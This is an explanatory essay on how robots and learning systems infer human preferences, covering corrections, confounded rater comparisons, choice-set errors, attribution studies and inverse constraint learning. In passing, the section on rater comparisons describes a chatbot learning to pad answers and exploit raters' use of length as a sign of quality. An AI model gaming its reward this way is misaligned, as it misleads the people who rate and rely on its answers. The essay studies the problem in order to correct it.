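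They prove that the behavioural and original definitions agree if the agent always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. People often don't meet these conditions. If Dana opens the window every morning out of habit, she will open it even when the room is already cool, and the robot will wrongly conclude that she was never trying to cool the room.

Guaranteeing an outcome can also change what the agent believes or wants. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm, so the refusal doesn't show that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, even though a naive reading of the test implies that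 it had. Likewise, Dana might open the window because she dislikes air conditioning, and the robot could learn nothing from that about why she had opened it on other days.

### Which part of a push was meant

People often correct a robot arm by pushing it, and a single push changes several things at once. Someone who wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee lower may also tilt the cup. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which extends a 2018 conference paper by Bajcsy and others, studies what the robot should learn from such a push. The robot in the study treats the push as evidence about the person's reward function, whereas many robots treat it as a disturbance and return to their planned path once the person lets go.

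The robot first works out the path the person seems to want by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose it is 0.5, and a push raises closeness to the table by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2 on scales from 0 to 1. The weight on closeness rises by 0.3 and the weight on tilt by 0.1, so the robot learns to try to tilt the cup.

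The researchers instead assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot works out which feature would best explain the push and changes only that feature's weight. To make this fast enough for the robot to do while moving, the researchers also assume that changing one weight mainly affects its own feature, so the robot can pick the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on closeness still increases by 0.3, but the weight on tilt stays the same.

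In simulations, the two rules worked equally well when the simulated person made perfect corrections. When the person tended to accidentally pull the arm towards their own body, they had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm with seven joints. The researchers told them what the arm should do and which rule it was using. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. One-at-a-time learning should help most when only one thing is wrong, but the results were less tidy:

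| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned weights and the true goal | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Accuracy on cup angle | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Accuracy on height | All at once better | One at a time better |

One possible reason for the exception is that the one-at-a-time robot learns nothing about height from a push if the largest change is an accidental tilt. The study also had only 12 participants, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds.

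The rule fails if someone means to change two things with one push, or if the accidental change is the largest. It would fail in the same way if a coding agent applied it to a programmer's edits. A programmer who fixes one line may save the file in an editor that also removes stray spaces from 200 others. The agent would conclude that the programmer meant to remove the spaces, because that changed more lines.

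It also fails if the robot has no feature for what the person is correcting. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), someone pushes the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, so it changes the weight on distance to the table instead. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its features explain each push and learn less from pushes they explain badly. This reduces incorrect learning, but the robot still doesn't find out what the person wanted.

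What a person says while making a correction can show which of its effects they intended. If a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from some traffic cones, they may want to avoid the cones, change lanes or get closer to a puddle. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) combines such corrections with what the person says at the time. If the driver says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model marks the cones as relevant and suggests how much their weight in the reward should change. The correction can then change that weight freely, while the weights on features the driver didn't mention stay almost fixed. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, this reduced the error in the learned rewards by over 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining them with language in simpler ways. The method relies on the language model interpreting the person correctly and assigning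 the right level of confidence to its interpretation. It also relies on the driver mentioning everything that matters. If the driver was also trying to change lanes but mentions only the cones, the car will learn very little about lanes.

### What raters wanted and what came with it

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they learn from people's comparisons. They show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a program that scores each answer, to predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the noisily rational model with b = 1 and the two answers as the options.

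Suppose raters want complete answers and choose the more complete one 90% of the time, but in every pair that answer is also the longer one. The difference in score must then be about 2.2, but the data don't show how much comes from completeness and how much from length. A training method that penalizes large weights will give each 1.1. A chatbot trained to score well will pad its answers, since padding is easier than finding something more to say.

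Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that the problem gets worse when the data contain irrelevant features that accompany what people want, when people's stated preferences are noisy, and when the model can't observe everything that matters. Systems trained on the resulting rewards moved into situations unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it to CoinRun, where "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward until someone moves the coin.

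Pairs in which the more complete answer is shorter would help show whether raters care about completeness or length, which more pairs of the same kind would not do. Raters will still choose the more complete answer 90% of the time if they care only about completeness, 50% if they care about both equally, and 10% if they care only about length. This test depends on having such pairs, and it assumes that no third feature, such as a confident tone, accompanies completeness in them as well.

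Repeated training can turn a slight bias into a large one. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe how this happens. A language model produces new answers, a reward model or the language model itself judges which are better, and the language model then trains on those choices. If the answers already lean towards some feature and the judge favours it, each round adds to the bias.

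Their remedy is to record both which answer people preferred and why. They started with 10,000 comparisons and asked another language model, GPT-4o, to guess the reasons for each choice, such as conciseness, format or tone. For each new question, a classifier predicts which features people would want in the answer. The method adjusts these predictions so that each feature is wanted as often as in the original comparisons, then turns them into instructions for the model.

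In tests with a small open model, this method kept the mix of features closer to the original than two existing methods did. It also reduced the drift towards longer answers, although Kim and colleagues had not designed it to do so. The model's score on a benchmark that corrects for answer length improved by 7.66% over its starting point, a gain 2.11% larger than a standard method of repeated training achieved.

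The extra information in this method is GPT-4o's guesses about the raters' reasons, which the raters never confirmed. If a rater chose an answer for its accuracy and GPT-4o attributed the choice to the answer's format, the method will preserve a preference the rater didn't have. The method also treats the original mix of features as the right one, so it can stop a bias from growing but would not remove one that was there at the start.

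A cruder option is to subtract points for length. That needs no new data, but it assumes that nobody wants length for its own sake. Penalties on side effects have a similar problem when they stop a robot from making changes people want. Raters may well want some length or formatting. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow while cooking, and a worked example can make an explanation clearer without adding new facts.

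To find out whether raters value length itself, developers can apply the counterfactual test by showing them two versions of an answer that differ only in length. If raters choose the longer version half the time, length only accompanied something else they valued. If they choose it 60% of the time, length is worth about 0.4 on the scale above, and a reward model that gave it no weight would be wrong. The test works only if shortening the answer removes nothing else that raters value, which is hard to guarantee when the extra words are examples or explanations. The result may also differ between questions, since someone who asks for a train time probably wants a shorter answer than someone who asks how to prepare for an interview.

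Raters may consistently prefer the longer version without wanting length itself. A rater in a hurry, for example, may take a long answer with neat headings as a sign of care. To test for this, developers could tell raters beforehand that the two versions contain the same information. If the preference disappears, the raters were using length as evidence of quality, and a chatbot that learned to write long answers would be exploiting that shortcut.

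## Mistaking a lack of options for a preference

Asking why Dana opened the window makes sense only if she could have left it shut. If a warped frame kept the window from closing, finding it open every morning would not be evidence that she likes fresh air. Constraints like this are common in homes and offices. A tenant keeps a bicycle in the hall because the building has no shed, and a programmer calls a slow function because the company has no licence for the fast one. An observer who overlooks these constraints will wrongly conclude that the tenant prefers to keep the bicycle in the hall and that the programmer prefers the slow function.

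### How people allow for circumstances

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Harold Kelley described two principles that people seem to follow when they explain behaviour. Under the covariation principle, they attribute an effect to the possible cause that tends to be present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. If Dana is the only person who puts a mug on the papers at a shared desk, and she does it every day and at other desks too, the reason is probably something about her. If everyone who uses the desk does it and Dana does it nowhere else, the desk is probably short of space.

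Kelley called these comparisons consensus (whether other people do the same), consistency (whether this person does it every time) and distinctiveness (whether this person does it only here). McArthur (1972) gave participants descriptions of someone's emotions, opinions, accomplishments or actions, along with all three kinds of information, and asked whether the cause was the person, the thing the person was responding to, the circumstances or some combination. Each kind of information affected the answers.

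Covariation needs many observations, but Kelley's discounting principle applies even to one. People give less weight to a possible cause when they know that another plausible cause was present. Khemlani and Oppenheimer's (2010) research review, *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, distinguishes this from the similar idea of explaining away. Suppose someone sees a wet lawn, concludes that their new sprinklers ran, and then reads that it rained overnight. Explaining away lowers their confidence that the sprinklers ran only to what it was before they saw the lawn, whereas discounting lowers it further. Researchers disagree about whether the further drop is reasonable. It would be if a sensor usually kept the sprinklers off in wet weather, because the rain would then be evidence that they hadn't run.

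How far belief in one cause should fall also depends on how reliably the other cause produces the effect. Rain always wets a lawn, and a mug always goes in the only free spot on a desk, but most pressures on people determine the result less reliably.

### The assigned essay

The classic evidence that people allow too little for circumstances comes from Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Cuba under Fidel Castro and said that another student had written it in a political science exam. The exam question, which the students also read, told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to do either. The students then estimated the writer's real opinion on ten items, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The average scores were:

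| Who decided the side | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Knowing about the instruction only halved the difference between the scores. If the students had disregarded essays written to order, the two scores in the bottom row would have been about the same. The students disagreed most about writers the exam had told to defend Castro. The variance of those scores was more than eight times that of any other group, apparently because some students took the essay as the writer's real opinion while others almost ignored it.

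Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed the instruction or doubted the story about the exam. They ran a second experiment with speeches for a college debate, and had some students write a speech for an assigned side before reading someone else's. Students still tended to take the assigned side as the debater's own opinion. Failing to follow an instruction can be better evidence of someone's opinion than following it. In the same experiment, when a debater with an assigned side argued both ways, students concluded that the debater privately opposed that side.

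Psychologists call this tendency the correspondence bias, because observers infer an opinion that corresponds to a person's behaviour even when they know that something constrained that behaviour. The best-known explanation, the "fundamental attribution error", is that people generally underestimate how much circumstances affect behaviour.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, think that psychologists compared the students with the wrong standard. An assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's opinion only if everybody obeys the instruction, and people often don't. They cite an experiment from 1980 in which fewer than 70% of students wrote an essay in support of a controversial school policy when told to. Their model adds the strength of the situation, s, to the strength of the person's own inclination, d:

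P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

The function is the same one that related effort to value, with s + d in place of reward minus cost. Suppose half of all students support Castro, with d = 2, and half oppose him, with d = −2. If they can choose a side, s is 0, and supporters write in his favour with probability 0.88 and opponents with probability 0.12. An essay for Castro then raises the probability that its writer supports him from 0.5 to 0.88. If the exam requires an essay for Castro and s is 2, supporters write one with probability 0.98 and opponents with probability 0.5. The essay still raises the probability of support to 0.66, because half of the opponents refuse to write it.

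Walker and colleagues reproduced the pattern Jones and Harris found under a wide range of assumptions. In their calculations, the inference almost disappears only when the pressure makes more than 98% of people comply. They did not fit the model to the students' scores, so they showed that some inference is reasonable, but not that the students inferred the right amount. The formula also covers pressure against an action. In one of their examples, a museum visitor who leaves money even though the donation jar is missing is probably more generous than one who gives after a staff member has pleaded for help.

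Reasonable inferences can still be inaccurate. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, built a similar model and found that readers' judgements were consistent with their assumptions about writers and instructions. But when people read essays that real participants had written to order, their estimates were closer to the essays than to the opinions the writers reported. Readers may therefore reason well but misjudge how easily people comply. Jennings also notes that even when readers are told a teacher assigned the side, the teacher may have taken the student's opinion into account. If teachers tend to assign students the side they already favour, the essay is evidence of the student's opinion even when every student obeys.

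A robot in an office with a clear-desk rule also needs to know how many people obey it, which it can't learn just by reading the rule. If nearly everyone obeys, an empty desk is hardly any evidence that its owner likes it empty, but if half the staff ignore the rule, it is fairly good evidence.

### Babies and a lamp

Researchers disagree about how early in life people start to take constraints into account when interpreting what others do. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported that 14-month-olds seemed to do so. The babies watched an adult switch on a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. Some babies could see that her hands were free. For the others, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the babies who had seen her hands free tried the lamp with their own foreheads, compared with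 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. Gergely and his colleagues concluded that the babies saw using her forehead as a choice worth copying only when she could have used her hands.

In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracts babies from what she does with her head. They first repeated the experiment and got similar results, with 71% of babies copying her when her hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. For another group, the adult put the blanket on before five minutes of play, so the babies were used to it by the time she touched the lamp. Her hands were still occupied, but 73% of these babies copied her. If they had been reasoning about her options, the extra time should have made the constraint more obvious and copying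 less likely.

The result of a further test was less clear. When the adult's hands were free but red smiley faces stood on the table, 53% of the babies copied her, which was not significantly different from either of the original figures. Each group had only 14 or 15 babies.

A third explanation is that babies copy movements that match what their own bodies do. They rest their hands on the table when they bend forward, as the adult did when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute the evidence for this explanation in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children in a laboratory, at home or at day care, and found no significant difference between the visible-hands and covered-hands conditions. However, the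 adults in this study gave no sign of being cold, so the children may not have understood why the blanket was there.

These experiments leave it uncertain whether babies reason about other people's options, but a machine that learns by imitation has to reason about them. If a robot watches someone with an arm in a sling open a jar by gripping it between their knees, it should learn the goal of opening the jar without copying the grip, which the person used only because they had one free hand.

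### The packet the shopper never noticed

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts and a dull wrapper, but she doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

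Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the flashy packet is worth 1 more to her than the dull one or 1 less. With b = 1, a shopper who had seen both would buy the flashy packet with probability 0.73 if she likes flashy packaging and 0.27 if she dislikes it. If the robot assumes she saw both, her purchase raises the probability that she likes flashy packaging from 0.5 to 0.73. But if she wanted peanuts and saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it whatever her taste, so the probability should stay at 0.5.

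Repetition makes the mistake worse. If she buys the flashy packet on ten trips, a robot that assumes she saw both each time will be 99.995% sure that she likes the packaging. If the robot instead starts out thinking it equally likely that she always sees both packets and that she never sees the dull one, it will be only 51% sure after the same ten trips. With b = 1, even a shopper who prefers the flashy packet would pick the dull one about a quarter of the time, so ten identical purchases suggest that she never saw it. This inference depends on the robot knowing b, because a more consistent shopper might buy her favourite ten times in a row.

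### Five kinds of wrong choice set

A robot can leave out options the person had, add options the person did not have, or do both. Freedman and colleagues classify cases by which of these errors the robot makes and by whether the person actually had the option, among all the real and assumed ones, that best fits what they really want. This gives five classes, excluding cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible. They leave those cases out because the robot can tell that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

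They tested the classes in four simulated gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. The robot started in one corner and had up to 35 steps to reach a goal worth 2 points in the opposite corner. Some squares contained varying amounts of lava, and each step also carried a penalty. The robot knew the value of the goal but had to learn the weights on lava and time from a path that a simulated person demonstrated.

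For each class and each map, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets, with one set in each pair for the person and the other for the robot to assume. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set. The researchers worked out what the robot would learn from that path, and how it would then behave, using the correct set and using the wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, so a negative figure means the error helped.

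| Class | Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some added | Yes | Too high | 0.00 |
| B2 | Too many | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some missing, some added | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

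The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The mean for B3 was high because of a few cases with very high regret. The highest was 24.7 points, compared with 1.6 in B2.

Counting a packet of peanuts the shopper hadn't noticed as one of her options made the robot more certain of her taste, whereas adding options in the gridworlds usually made it less certain. The shopper really had only one option, so a robot using the correct set would have learned nothing about her taste, and an extra option couldn't make it less certain. In the gridworlds, the robot could usually learn something from the correct set, and extra options could obscure it.

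### How a robot learns the opposite of the truth

Suppose a train has four carriages, each quieter than the one before. A passenger who likes quiet finds free seats only in carriages 1 and 2 and sits in carriage 2. A robot that sees the passenger there considers two equally probable tastes, one for quiet and one for noise. For a lover of quiet, each carriage is worth 1 more than the one before, and for a lover of noise, 1 less. With b = 1, the robot's conclusion depends on which carriages it thinks had seats:

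| Carriages the robot thinks had free seats | Probability that the passenger likes quiet |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (correct) | 0.73 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.27 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the robot assumes the passenger chose the noisiest carriage available and infers that they like noise. This is a B3 error, because the robot has added two carriages and left one out. Freedman and colleagues describe a person in the gridworlds who had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that all the other available paths were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long walks and as much lava as possible.

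The middle row is a B2 error. Since the robot's set includes everything the passenger could have done, it also includes carriage 1, which was worse than the one they chose. Passing up carriage 1 is some evidence that they like quiet, but here it is not enough to outweigh the two better carriages that the robot wrongly thinks they rejected. In a B2 example from the gridworlds, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but it also inferred that they liked long walks, when they actually disliked them.

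Freedman and colleagues also simulated a plausible human mistake. People tend to think of a goal as the place to finish, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended there. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person overlooked it and demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the better path. That one extra path in the robot's assumed set of options led to a regret of 0.67.

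### When the error cancels out

Freedman and colleagues prove that classes A1 and A2 must have exactly opposite effects on regret. Let R(X) be the true reward the robot earns if it interprets the person's choice using choice set X. If X is the correct set and the robot assumes Y, its regret is R(X) − R(Y), and in the reverse case it is R(Y) − R(X). When the two cases are equally probable, the average regret is zero.

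The proof requires the person to make the same choice from both sets. The simulated person in classes A1 and A2 does this because the best option is always available. But the proof does not apply when a constraint has changed what the person did, as it had for the passenger. A robot most needs information about constraints in those cases.

A wrong assumption can, by luck, make a robot's inference more accurate. If the shopper happens to like flashy packaging, the robot that wrongly assumes she compared the packets assigns a probability of 0.73 to the truth, while a robot with a correct model of what she saw assigns it only 0.5.

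Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots err on the side of assuming a large choice set. The robot is then less likely to leave out something the person could have done, which reduces the risk of a B3 error, the kind that produced the worst results. In the train example, adding carriage 1 to the robot's set raised the probability of the truth from 0.12 to 0.27.

But the advice has limits. In the examples of the shopper and the person who looked only at paths to the goal, the problem was a choice set that was too large. Adding the dull packet gives a harmless A2 error if the shopper likes flashy packaging and a harmful B2 error if she doesn't. The robot cannot tell which error it would make without already knowing the taste it is trying to learn. The average benefit in class A2 was also only 0.04 points. And the researchers drew most of the choice sets at random, whereas real people's limits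 follow patterns, such as noticing what is at eye level.

They also suggest that a robot could look for choices that seem implausible given the options it assumes the person had, and check with the person. If a passenger who always wears earplugs sits in a noisy carriage, it would be more useful for the robot to ask whether the other carriages were full than to watch another journey.

### Ignorance and temptation

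People's beliefs can limit their choices as much as the available options do. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that infers a person's beliefs and preferences together. Like most such programs, it assumes that people are noisily rational, but it calculates the value of each action from what the person believes, not from what is true.

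In one of their scenarios, someone reaches a vegetarian café by a roundabout route that passes a closed noodle shop. An observer who looks only at where the person ate would conclude that the person prefers the café. But the person may have set out for noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

Suppose there are only two places to eat, a noodle shop that is closed and a café, and half of all people prefer each. People take the route past the noodle shop 90% of the time if they are heading for noodles and 10% of the time if they are heading for the café. If half of the people who prefer noodles don't know that the shop is closed, 50% of all people who prefer noodles will take that route, compared with 10% of people who prefer the café. The probability that someone who walked past the noodle shop and ate at the café prefers noodles is then 0.83. If everyone knew about the closure, it would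 be 0.5.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the roundabout route. Another 31 explained why someone had walked to a doughnut shop when another branch of the same chain was nearer. People often suggested ignorance, for example that the person did not know about the nearer branch. In both cases, the three explanations that best fitted the program's calculations were also the three people gave most often.

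The program also covers people who know their options but give in to temptation. It uses hyperbolic discounting, a model in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In a simple version, a reward d minutes away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d.

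Suppose a café meal is worth 10 to someone and a doughnut 6. When they leave home, the doughnut shop is five minutes away and the café is seven, so the doughnut counts for 1 and the meal for 1.25, and they head for the café. When they reach the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal, still two minutes away, for about 3.3, so they stop and eat the doughnut. Someone who expected this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

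The option a person chooses most often may not be the one they prefer. Evans and colleagues showed their program three outings in which a person went twice to a doughnut shop and once to a café, taking a route to the café that avoided temptation. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to show that most people would agree.

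Calling the café the real preference also assumes a definition of preference. Evans and colleagues count the value of each meal before any discount for delay, which fits a smoker who wants to quit but fits less well someone who simply enjoys changing their mind. The difference between these cases would matter for a robot that does the shopping, which might either stock up on doughnuts because its owner keeps eating them or stop buying them when its owner would like one.

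### Films nobody was shown

Large amounts of data do not remove the problem. A streaming service may record millions of choices, but people can only watch films they come across, and they mostly come across what the service recommends. If the service treats every film someone hasn't watched as one they rejected, it will infer that people dislike the films it rarely shows them, and then show those films even less.

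Ratings are misleading for a similar reason. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users love horror and would give a certain horror film five stars, while the other 900 would give it one. If everyone rated the film, it would average 1.4. But the service shows it to 80% of the horror fans and only 10% of the others, and everyone who sees it rates it. The film gets 80 ratings of five stars and 90 of one star, which average about 2.9.

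Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, a method that statisticians also use when doctors have not assigned treatments at random. Each rating counts in inverse proportion to the probability of observing it:

weight of a rating = 1 / P(the service observes this person's rating of this film)

Each five-star rating in the example counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each one-star rating counts 10 times. The 80 fans then stand for 100 people and the 90 others for 900, which brings the average back to 1.4.

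The method recovers what people like if the probabilities are correct and none of them is zero. If the service never shows the film to people outside the horror audience, there are no ratings from them to weight. Very small probabilities make the result less reliable. If the service had shown the film to only 1% of the others, nine people would each count 100 times, and one careless click could noticeably change the result. A service can reduce these problems by occasionally recommending films at random and recording how often it does so.

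### Options people did not consider

Economists face the same difficulty when they use purchases to estimate how much people dislike risk. Suppose a driver pays an extra $60 a year for car insurance that would save them $400 if they made a claim, and the chance of a claim is 5% a year. The extra cover is worth $20 a year on average, so paying three times that suggests a strong dislike of risk. But if the website showed the cheaper policy only on a page the driver never opened, the purchase isn't evidence of that dislike.

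*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that everyone considered at least a certain number of policies, without guessing which ones, and chose the best of those. If there are five policies and everyone considered at least four, at most one policy can be better for a person than the one they bought. This rules out any level of risk aversion that would make two or more of the others better.

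This gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate, and the range depends on the minimum number of policies we assume each driver considered. If every driver considered all five, the policy each one chose must be the one they preferred. If some drivers may have considered only one, their purchases don't rule out any preferences. A wider range is less convenient, but it is better than a precise estimate based on comparisons the drivers never made.

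Changes in price can help show which options people noticed. If the shopper buys less of the flashy packet when its price rises but never switches to the dull one, even when it is nearly free, she probably hasn't seen it. But she may instead hate dull packaging, so handing her the dull packet would be a better test.

### Defaults that nobody changed

Sometimes people could easily have chosen otherwise but never made a choice. Many employers enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. If 80% of the staff are in the plan, we can't conclude that 80% want to be, because some of them may never have thought about it.

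*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows what an observer can learn by comparing choices under two defaults. Suppose 80% of staff are in the plan when enrolment is automatic, but only 30% join when they have to sign up. If the two groups are otherwise alike and nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is, then 30% would be in the plan under either default, 20% would stay out under either, and the remaining 50% go along with the default.

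Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option, and that the default does not change which option is better for them. Of these 50 people, 30 (60%) prefer the plan. The observer can't tell from the comparison what the others prefer, so the share of all staff who want the plan could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the others want it, to 80%, if all of them do. To extend the 60% to everyone, the observer has to assume that people who follow defaults have the same preferences as those who don't. That could easily be wrong, for example if the people who follow defaults are mostly young and have other uses for the money.

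A coding agent could make the same comparison when it finds a database that stores customer identifiers as numbers. If the software that created the database once used numbers by default and later switched to text, the agent could compare older and newer projects to see how often programmers override each default. If a project uses numbers even though the default was text, that is good evidence that somebody wanted numbers. If numbers were the default, the agent would need more evidence, such as a comment from the programmer or another system that sorts by those numbers.

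## Learning the constraints along with the preferences

A robot that has been told which carriages were full can correctly interpret a passenger's choice of seat. If it hasn't been told, it may still be able to infer such limits from what people do, which is called inverse constraint learning. For example, if everyone who crosses a yard walks the long way round the lawn, perhaps they aren't allowed on it. The limits include what people must not do as well as what they can't do. Inverse constraint learning keeps these limits separate from the reward function, so a place people avoid need not be one they dislike.

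### How a ban explains what people did

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the observer already knows the reward function, and look for the constraint that best explains a set of recorded paths. They use the noisily rational model, with whole paths as the options and b = 1. Forbidding a region removes every path through it from the options. The probabilities of the remaining paths must still add up to 1, so each becomes more probable.

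Suppose ten equally good paths lead across the yard, five of them cross the lawn, and six recorded trips all avoid it. Each recorded trip had a probability of 1 in 10 if all ten paths are open, and 1 in 5 if the lawn is off limits. A ban therefore makes the six trips 2^6, or 64, times more probable. But if only one yard in 100 has such a rule, the probability that this one does is still only about 0.39 after the six trips. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally probable beforehand, so they compare only how well each one explains the paths.

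On that basis alone, the best explanation would always be that everything people didn't do was forbidden. Suppose the six trips used only three of the five paths that avoid the lawn, and the two unused paths both go through a gate. Assuming that the gate is also banned would make the trips another (5/3)^6, or about 21, times more probable. But someone choosing at random among five open paths would use exactly three of them in six trips about a third of the time.

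Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore adds constraints one at a time. It looks at the states, actions and features that never occur in the recorded paths, and bans the one that would rule out the largest share of the paths it had expected. It then recalculates and repeats until the next ban would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. The improvement is the average rise in the natural logarithm of each trip's probability, which is 0.69 for the lawn and 0.51 for the gate. A threshold of 0.6 would correctly ban only the lawn, but the threshold of 0.1 that the researchers used in their main tests would also ban the gate. More data would help, because after 20 trips the chance that a person choosing at random had never used the gate would be about 1 in 27,000.

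The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 recorded paths. The constraints it found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so hardly any paths would have gone that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten paths and a very low threshold, the algorithm could fit the data closely, but many of the constraints it found were false.

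In another experiment, researchers learned the reward function from walks across a floor without an obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle placed there. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also banned three squares where nothing stood. It can only learn constraints that every recorded path obeys, so if one person ignored a "keep off the grass" sign, it could not learn that the lawn was off limits.

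### A ban or a strong dislike

People who hate wet grass would take the same six trips. If crossing the lawn lowers their reward by 5 points, they avoid it with probability 0.993 on each trip and 0.96 on all six. This dislike makes the trips about 61 times more probable than they would be if people had no reason to avoid the lawn. A ban makes them 64 times more probable, so the trips barely help to tell the dislike from a ban.

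The explanations predict different behaviour when people have more to gain from crossing. Suppose building work makes the other paths so long that crossing the lawn is now worth 10 points more than going round, before subtracting any dislike of crossing. People with a dislike of 5 will cross with probability 0.993, while people who obey a ban will still go round. One more trip round the lawn is therefore about 149 times as probable under the ban as under a dislike of 5. However, a dislike of 20 would explain that trip too, so a refused incentive shows only the minimum that someone cares, as does the effort they put into a task.

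The difference between a penalty and a constraint matters when a robot uses what it has learned in a new situation. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that learned a penalty with programs that learned a constraint. Both kinds learned from an expert that avoided forbidden squares in four simulated grids. In the new versions of the four grids, the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, respectively, and the chance of a random step rose from 5% to 10%.

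The penalty took less data to learn, but in the new versions it led to programs that entered forbidden squares. The learned constraints kept the programs out of these squares and let them earn nearly as much reward as the expert. Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint, which permits no violations, stays effective wherever the original and new situations forbid the same tempting actions. This guarantee doesn't cover soft constraints, which limit only how much of something happens on average.

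These tests favoured constraints because the expert was obeying one. If people only dislike wet grass, a robot that learned a ban will refuse to cross the lawn even to reach a child who has fallen, while one that learned a penalty will cross. When the trips fit both explanations, the choice should depend on which mistake would be worse. For example, a robot could stay off the lawn on ordinary errands and ask someone when it has an unusually strong reason to cross.

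### Which limits apply to a robot

Even a correctly inferred constraint may have any of several origins. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of driving that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a particular car may never go above 100 km/h because of the speed limit, or above 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method would represent both limits as the same kind of constraint. A self-driving car with a stronger engine should obey the speed limit but doesn't have to stay below 4 m/s².

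| Kind of limit | Example | Should a robot keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The owner can't reach the top shelf | Only if the robot can't reach it either |
| Rule set by others | Nobody may walk on the lawn | Yes, if the rule is meant to cover robots |
| Self-imposed rule | A vegetarian never buys meat | Yes when shopping for that person, but not necessarily for a guest |

Kelley's comparisons between people and places can help tell these apart. If short people never use the top shelf and tall people do, the limit is probably physical. If everyone avoids one lawn but walks on others, that lawn probably has its own rule. If one person buys no meat in any shop, they are probably following a personal rule.

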